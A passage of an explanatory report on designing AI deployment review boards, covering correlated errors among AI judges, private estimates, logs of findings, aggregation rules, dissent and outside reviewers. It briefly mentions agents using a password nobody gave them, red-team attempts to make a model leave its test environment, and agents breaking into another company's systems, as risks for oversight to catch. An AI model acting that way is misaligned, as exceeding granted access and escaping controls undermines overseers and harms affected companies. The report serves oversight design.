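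If matching the experts meant being right, Fable 5's opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60/40), and an expert's would have one of about 3.3 (77/23). Two experts who agree and make independent mistakes would then justify 92 percent confidence. If Fable 5 disagreed with them, that confidence should fall only to 88 percent.

However, both people and models may have had too little time or information. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5's score rose with longer reasoning, from 48 percent at a low effort setting to 60 percent at the maximum. A company would therefore have to test a model under the conditions in which it planned to use it.

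Many studies have found that models repeat each other's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

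*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At that correlation, three forecasters count as only about 1.2 independent ones. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other research. One of the models, GPT-4o, is also now old.

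The problem also appears in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two AI responses. On a general test, each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The table compares panels on that test and on one with pairs from a safety dataset.

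| Panel | General test: independent judges | General test: majority right | Safety test: independent judges | Safety test: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93% | 1.4 | 68% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90% | 2.0 | 67% |
| All six and five weaker open models | 3.8 | 92% | 3.1 | 71% |

Adding weaker models made the panel more independent, because their errors had almost no correlation with those of the stronger models, but it did not reliably make the panel more accurate. On the general test, the three strongest models did slightly better without the weaker ones. On the safety test, those three were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time. Most differences between the panels are small enough to be due to chance.

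Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between companies as within one. Kohli tested voting rules that give more weight to better judges. These rules closed at most 11 percent of the gap between a panel of models and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

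These studies mostly compare models with other models, while a human committee needs to know whether a model makes the same mistakes as its members. Suppose five reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Together they are equivalent to about 2.3 independent reviewers. Adding a sixth similar reviewer raises that to 2.4, while adding an equally accurate model whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 3.3. A somewhat less accurate model with unrelated errors could still be more useful than a sixth reviewer. But a model that learned about AI risk from the same papers as the reviewers might make the same mistakes.

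A model that takes part in the discussion may respond to arguments differently from a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used both small panels of people and mixed panels of people and models. Its title gives a reason to collect a model's judgment separately instead of assuming that debate will correct it.

### Which procedures have the best evidence

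The ranking below gives most weight to controlled trials in which researchers knew the right answer or could measure quality another way. It places procedures tested by several teams above those supported by a single striking result. Researchers have stronger evidence that people discount advice than that any particular remedy works, so the ranking includes only the remedy.

| Rank | Procedure | Evidence | Participants |
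|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private estimates, then feedback or discussion, then revision | Many trials, usually with a gain over a plain average, but few with private evidence | Mostly students, some experts |
| 2 | Real dissent, or a devil's advocate if there is none | Several trials, with real dissent more effective than assigned dissent | Students, employees and managers |
| 3 | Known expert roles, and facts before opinions | Several trials in which groups discussed more facts, with less consistent effects on decisions | Students |
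| 4 | Advice before the decision-maker forms a view | Three studies by one team, on calorie estimates | Volunteers judging foods |
| 5 | Averaging several groups | One very large experiment and a small replication, on general knowledge | Event audience and students |
| 6 | AI models as extra reviewers | Tests of models' judgment and shared errors, but little evidence from mixed committees | Mainly AI models |

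Of the procedures covered here, only those in third place were tested solely on students. Professionals might gain less from being told who the experts are, because colleagues often know already. They might gain more from hearing the facts before opinions, because a senior colleague's opinion is harder to ignore than a fellow student's.

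## How to structure a deployment review board

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for deciding whether to release an AI model, but a company can build one from parts that researchers have tested separately. The table lists the steps in the order a board would follow them. "Trials" means controlled experiments, mostly with students, support the step. "Inference" means the step follows from theory, accidents or the record of other committees.

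| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company chooses members with different evidence and different leanings | Trials for the value of real disagreement, inference for the rest |
| 2 | Staff log every finding and who has seen it, and anyone in the company can add one | Trials for written facts and known experts, inference for the staff route |
| 3 | Members read the log and privately write down probabilities | Trials |
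| 4 | Members go through the facts before anyone gives a verdict | Trials, with less consistent effects on decisions |
| 5 | Members discuss the largest gaps between their estimates | Inference from trials in which seeing others' reasons helped |
| 6 | Members privately revise their probabilities | Trials |
| 7 | One officer decides and records the reasons and any dissents | Inference |
| 8 | The company scores members' short-term predictions | Trials in forecasting tournaments, inference for release decisions |

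### Choosing members

Five to seven members are probably enough, and where they come from matters more than how many there are. Five colleagues from one team whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, while five people from different teams with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8. A new board cannot measure these correlations, so the company must rely on rough signs, such as whether candidates trained under the same people or approved the same earlier models.

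For each main danger, at least one member should have read the raw evidence. The board should also include at least two people who lean toward delay and two who lean toward release, since a lone skeptic rarely changes a group's decision. Before appointing members, the company can learn candidates' leanings by asking them to estimate the risks of past models. One seat could rotate among people who have not approved any earlier version of the model.

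The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes guidance on independence. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models can sign the code to help them comply with EU law. Signatories divide responsibility for risk into four roles. They can choose their own arrangement, but the EU presumes a company complies with this part of the code if it follows the one below.

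| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board of directors, or another independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it, such as the heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product |
| Assurance that the process works | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

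A review board's work falls mainly under support and monitoring, so its chair should not run research or product. OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. This could give safety staff better access to the evidence, but a review chair in that position would be judging models their own department built.

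The EU code also calls for giving the people who manage risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, and for incentives that discourage them from taking too much risk. A company could apply this to a review board by not tying members' bonuses to the release date.

State laws give less direct help with choosing members. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly because a California law, SB-53, requires a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that SB-53 also requires quarterly risk reports, and that companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for both SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. A company can meet these reporting duties even if its board is badly chosen. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document for developers that draws on both the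 EU code and SB-53, with sections on responsibility for risk and independent outside assessors.

### A log of who knows what

Before members form a view, staff should list the findings and who has examined each one. For an invented model, part of the log might look like this:

| Finding | Who has seen the raw data | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below the company's warning level on hacking tests | All five members | Statistician |
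| A red team could not make the model leave its test environment in 40 attempts | Model developer and statistician | Statistician |
| During training, agents twice used a password that nobody had given them | Security engineer | Nobody |

The chair can see from the last row that someone else should read the security engineer's data before the meeting. The log should also record which findings come from the same tests, so that members do not count them twice. For each incident, it should give the number of similar runs that had no incident. Two incidents in 50 runs are much more worrying than two in 50,000. The managers who approved the Challenger launch went wrong partly because they looked only at flights with damage.

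Summaries can hide problems, so members also need some of the original material. Signatories to the EU code must give regulators at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A review board could ask for the same and have someone other than the evaluation's designers choose the samples.

Some findings will come from people outside the board, like the OpenAI team that noticed agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has an anonymous route for reporting suspected breaches of its safety policy and promises to protect people who use it from retaliation. A review board needs a broader route, because a strange test result may not breach any policy. The route should also let the chair question anonymous senders, since the board may need the raw data. The chair should reply to every submission before the company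 decides, so senders know the board has seen their evidence.

Staff will use the route only if they trust it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the company's review bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure how they were allowed to work with outside experts. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Koch (2026), writing on behalf of a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the dangers of letting companies do so.

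Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three researchers, employees who don't know where the limits are may keep findings to themselves. The researchers asked for clear written rules on working with outsiders, which would help whatever happened in their own case. A company can also use anonymous surveys to check whether staff trust the process for raising concerns. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that these surveys find staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. Another is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

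### From private estimates to discussion

The board should ask about a specific harm, period and set of safeguards, because members' answers to "Is this model safe?" may be impossible to compare. For example, it could ask for the probability that within a year of release, with the proposed safeguards, the model will materially contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Members should also list the findings that most affected their estimate and the best evidence against it. If two members cite the same red-team result, the chair will know not to treat their estimates as independent.

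Members should estimate the risk separately from recommending what to do about it. Williams and Freund describe how, under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A reviewer who knows that an estimate of 5 percent means a delay may similarly be tempted to write 4. Asking for a separate estimate reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it, because members can often guess the limit even if nobody mentions it.

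Members write their first estimates after reading the log, because people who commit themselves early tend to discount later evidence. The chair keeps these estimates private while members go through the facts, starting with those that only one person knows. The chair then shows everyone the estimates without names, and the board spends most of its time on the largest gaps between them.

Some gaps will close once a colleague corrects a misreading or supplies a missing fact. Others come from different expectations about, for example, how quickly criminals will get around a safeguard. The board can test some of these expectations, for example by giving outside testers two weeks to break the safeguard and having members write down beforehand how much each result would change their estimates. If members agree about the risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking, more discussion of the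 evidence will not help, and the question should go to whoever makes the decision.

If nobody on the board disagrees, the chair can assign someone to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs include a version of this. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), reports that after a team completes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent report with their own estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Requiring an estimate and a reply makes the objections harder to dismiss as role-play. But someone from the same team may share its blind spots, so a deployment board should choose someone outside the team to write the report.

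### Four members for release and one against

Suppose a company thinks that wrongly releasing a dangerous model would be 20 times as costly as wrongly delaying a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of release is 20p and the expected cost of delay is 1 − p. Delay is the better choice when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

The company should therefore delay whenever the risk exceeds about 4.8 percent. With a cost ratio of 10 the limit would be 9.1 percent, and with a ratio of 50 it would be 2.0 percent. Leaders should set the ratio before they see the board's estimates. Otherwise, they could choose a ratio that gives the answer they want.

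After reading the log, the model developer puts the risk at 2 percent, the biologist and the policy specialist each at 3, the statistician at 4 and the security engineer at 25.

| How the company combines the estimates | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 to 1 for release | Release |
| Average of the probabilities | 7.4% | Delay |
| Average of the log-odds | 4.6% | Release |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the decision depends on the formula. Members could also manipulate either average. If the other four kept their estimates, a member who wanted a delay could get one by estimating 12 percent when the company averages probabilities, or 28 percent when it averages log-odds.

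It is more useful for the chair to ask the engineer what evidence makes them so worried. To move from 3 percent (odds of 3 to 97) to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3), a person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11. According to the log, only the engineer has seen the data on agents using a password that nobody gave them, so that data may be the evidence.

The engineer explains the incidents, and the statistician reads the raw data. What they find should determine the decision:

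| What the board learns | Likelihood ratio | Members' new estimates | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents searched for the password on purpose, and the released model could do the same | 11 | 18 to 31% | Delay |
| They did so on purpose, but the released model will have tighter controls | 3 | 6 to 11% | Delay |
| A software fault gave them the password | 1 | 2 to 4% | Release |

In the first two cases, the majority would have released a model that all five members would want to delay once they knew the facts. In the third, averaging the probabilities would have delayed a model that all five considered safe enough. The engineer's colleagues can change their minds without accepting the engineer's full estimate. A member who starts at 3 percent should favor delay if the incidents are just 1.7 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one.

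The board may not be able to check the finding before the planned release date. Suppose the risk is 25 percent if the engineer is right about the incidents and 3 percent if not. The company should then wait if it thinks the engineer has more than an 8 percent chance of being right, because an 8 percent chance puts the overall risk at about 4.8 percent. Four colleagues who have not seen the data can rarely be 92 percent sure that the engineer, who has seen it, is wrong.

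After the discussion, members privately revise their estimates. If the engineer still says 25 percent and the others still say about 3 percent, the officer who decides should receive both figures and the reasons for them, not only an average that no member believes.

### Recording the decision and scoring it later

The officer should write down the decision, the risk estimate behind it, and what would invalidate the reasoning. Members can attach dissents with their own estimates and supporting evidence. Signatories to the EU code already have to explain to regulators why they consider a model's risks acceptable, how they reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

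The code also says a company should update its report on a model after changes such as further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. A board could reopen its own decisions for the same reasons. CSET explains that companies following the code must repeat the full risk assessment for major deployment decisions, including significant updates to a model already on sale. In the worked example, a release that depended on tighter controls would need another review if someone later loosened them.

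The company may never learn whether the board was right about the risk of a catastrophe, but it can score members' forecasts on questions that can be answered sooner. It could ask whether testers will get past the safeguards within 30 days, or how many serious alerts the monitoring system will raise in the first month of internal use. Some questions should be answerable even if the company delays the release, or it will be able to score forecasts only about the models it approved.

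It takes many scored forecasts to tell which members are more accurate. Suppose the events being forecast happen 25 percent of the time, and one member always says 25 percent while another always says 10 percent. The company would need about 260 questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the first member is more accurate. With ten models a year and ten questions about each, that would take about two and a half years, or longer if questions about the same model tend to have related answers. This is still much faster than waiting for enough release decisions to turn out right or wrong.

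The company should be careful about using the scores to choose members. In the tournament on existential risk, people's accuracy on questions with known answers was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the long term. A member who predicts alerts well may therefore be no better at judging the chance of a catastrophe. It is safer to use the scores to show members where they are overconfident.

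### When outside reviewers should give their view

Outside reviewers can change a decision only if they comment before the company makes it. But if they first read a draft that puts the risk at 3 percent, they may move toward that figure. Suppose a reviewer who would have said 8 percent reads the draft and says 5.5 instead. If the executive averages that with the company's 3 percent, the result is 4.25 percent, which is below the 4.8 percent limit. If the reviewer had said 8 percent, the average would have been 5.5 percent and the model would have stayed in testing.

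The company should give outside reviewers the log at the same time as the board and ask for their estimates before showing them the board's. The reviewers can then join the discussion of the largest gaps between estimates and publish their comments after the decision. This order follows from the experiments on independent estimates, but nobody has tested it with outside reviewers of AI models.

Comments after the decision are still useful because they let the public judge whether the company took the warnings seriously. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers comment on whether its Risk Reports contain enough information, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are justified. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their concerns, including about how Anthropic treated them. A company that consulted outsiders only in private could ignore them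 with few consequences, so it should consult them before the decision and let them comment publicly afterwards.

Current rules do not guarantee early advice. OpenAI's framework allows outside experts to help its Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed release but does not require the group to consult them. The EU code requires independent outside evaluators to test models, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A company can skip these tests if it shows that the model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Even when outside evaluators test a model, the board gets another finding but not a second opinion on all the evidence.

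Williams and Freund criticized Anthropic's February 2026 policy for requiring independent reviews only under narrow conditions, and wrote that the company would effectively be "grading its own homework." Anthropic had answered this kind of objection by saying that no well-established organizations existed to do the work. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could help create such organizations by promising to use them.

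Time is another difficulty, since Anthropic gives its outside reviewers 30 days. Reviewers who follow a model throughout training could respond much faster than those who first learn of it shortly before release. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company, and worried that it would use their dismissals as a reason to limit the auditors' access. But embedded reviewers can become too close to the people they assess, so a company might rotate them or ask a newcomer for another estimate.

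### The case for one accountable officer

A company could skip the board and let one officer read the evidence and decide. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, individuals who had all the facts did much better than groups that had to pool them. One person can also act quickly, apply a consistent standard to every model and take the blame for a mistake. But nobody has time to study the raw data behind every finding, and an officer working alone has no one to point out errors.

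A company can keep many of the advantages of both groups and individuals by having a group estimate the risk and one officer decide. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* divides the work between the Safety Advisory Group and leadership in a similar way. The arrangement proposed here would also give the officer every member's estimate and any dissents. The officer should read these before forming a view, since people who already have an opinion tend to give advice too little weight.

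The officer's power also needs limits. A reasonable rule would let the officer delay any release but require the directors' approval to go ahead if either the average of the board's final probabilities is above the limit or nobody has checked an important private finding. Similarly, Williams and Freund suggest requiring Anthropic's directors to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. Directors can be under commercial pressure too, but they would at least have to take responsibility for overriding the warning.

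OpenAI's guidelines for training runs use vetoes instead. According to Bu, each of the senior leaders who review a safety case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can stop the run. At the earlier reviewer error rates, three independent reviewers with vetoes would stop 97 percent of dangerous runs but also 27 percent of harmless ones. That many false stops may be acceptable if a run can restart after a few days, but would be harder to justify for releases if each wrong delay lasted months.

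### Speed, secrecy and blame

Review boards take time, and companies are releasing models more often. According to an OpenAI memo quoted by aidatumpoint, "release cycles have come down greatly." A board can save time by collecting estimates in writing and meeting only when necessary. If every member puts the risk far below the limit and someone has checked every important private finding, the officer could decide without a meeting. In the worked example, the unchecked password incidents would require a meeting even if all five members had estimated the risk at 1 percent.

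In an emergency, anyone on call should be able to pause a model, because a committee is too slow to stop agents that are already breaking into another company's systems. The board should then decide whether to resume. Bu reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. A company could also require a second opinion before a test continues when responders see an alert but dismiss it, as they did in June 2026.

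Companies also have reason to worry about leaks, since criminals and competitors could use a log of a model's most dangerous abilities. A company can restrict the technical details to a few people while telling the whole board what a finding means and how reliable it is. At least two members should see the details of each important finding, or nobody will be able to correct a mistake. Anthropic's policy commits it to sharing full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so a company can protect secrets without limiting its evidence to one or two executives.

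Another objection is that people feel less responsible when they share a decision. The Next Web raised a related concern about OpenAI's reorganization, which divided the assessment of catastrophic risks among several teams. A company can address this by naming one officer who is responsible for the final decision and recording who checked each finding. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines also make the leaders of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and any incident response, and include this in their performance reviews. But leaders who expect punishment for every incident have a reason not to report one, so a company should treat concealing an incident more severely than having one.

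If a model causes a disaster, lawyers for the victims could use a reviewer's written dissent to argue that the company knew about the danger. Executives may therefore discourage reviewers from writing dissents, or reviewers may soften them. A company cannot fully solve this problem, but avoiding formal dissents does not keep warnings private. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees emailed concerns about monitoring, and journalists later obtained messages about those concerns.

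According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), companies that produce safety cases have to put much of their reasoning in writing anyway, as safety-critical industries did before them. A company that can show how it investigated a warning may be in a better position than one with no record of considering it, though this will depend on the court and the facts. It could ask its lawyers to oversee the dissents in the hope of keeping them confidential, but then outside reviewers might not see them. At a minimum, the company should let board members record a finding and a probability without having to accuse anyone of recklessness.
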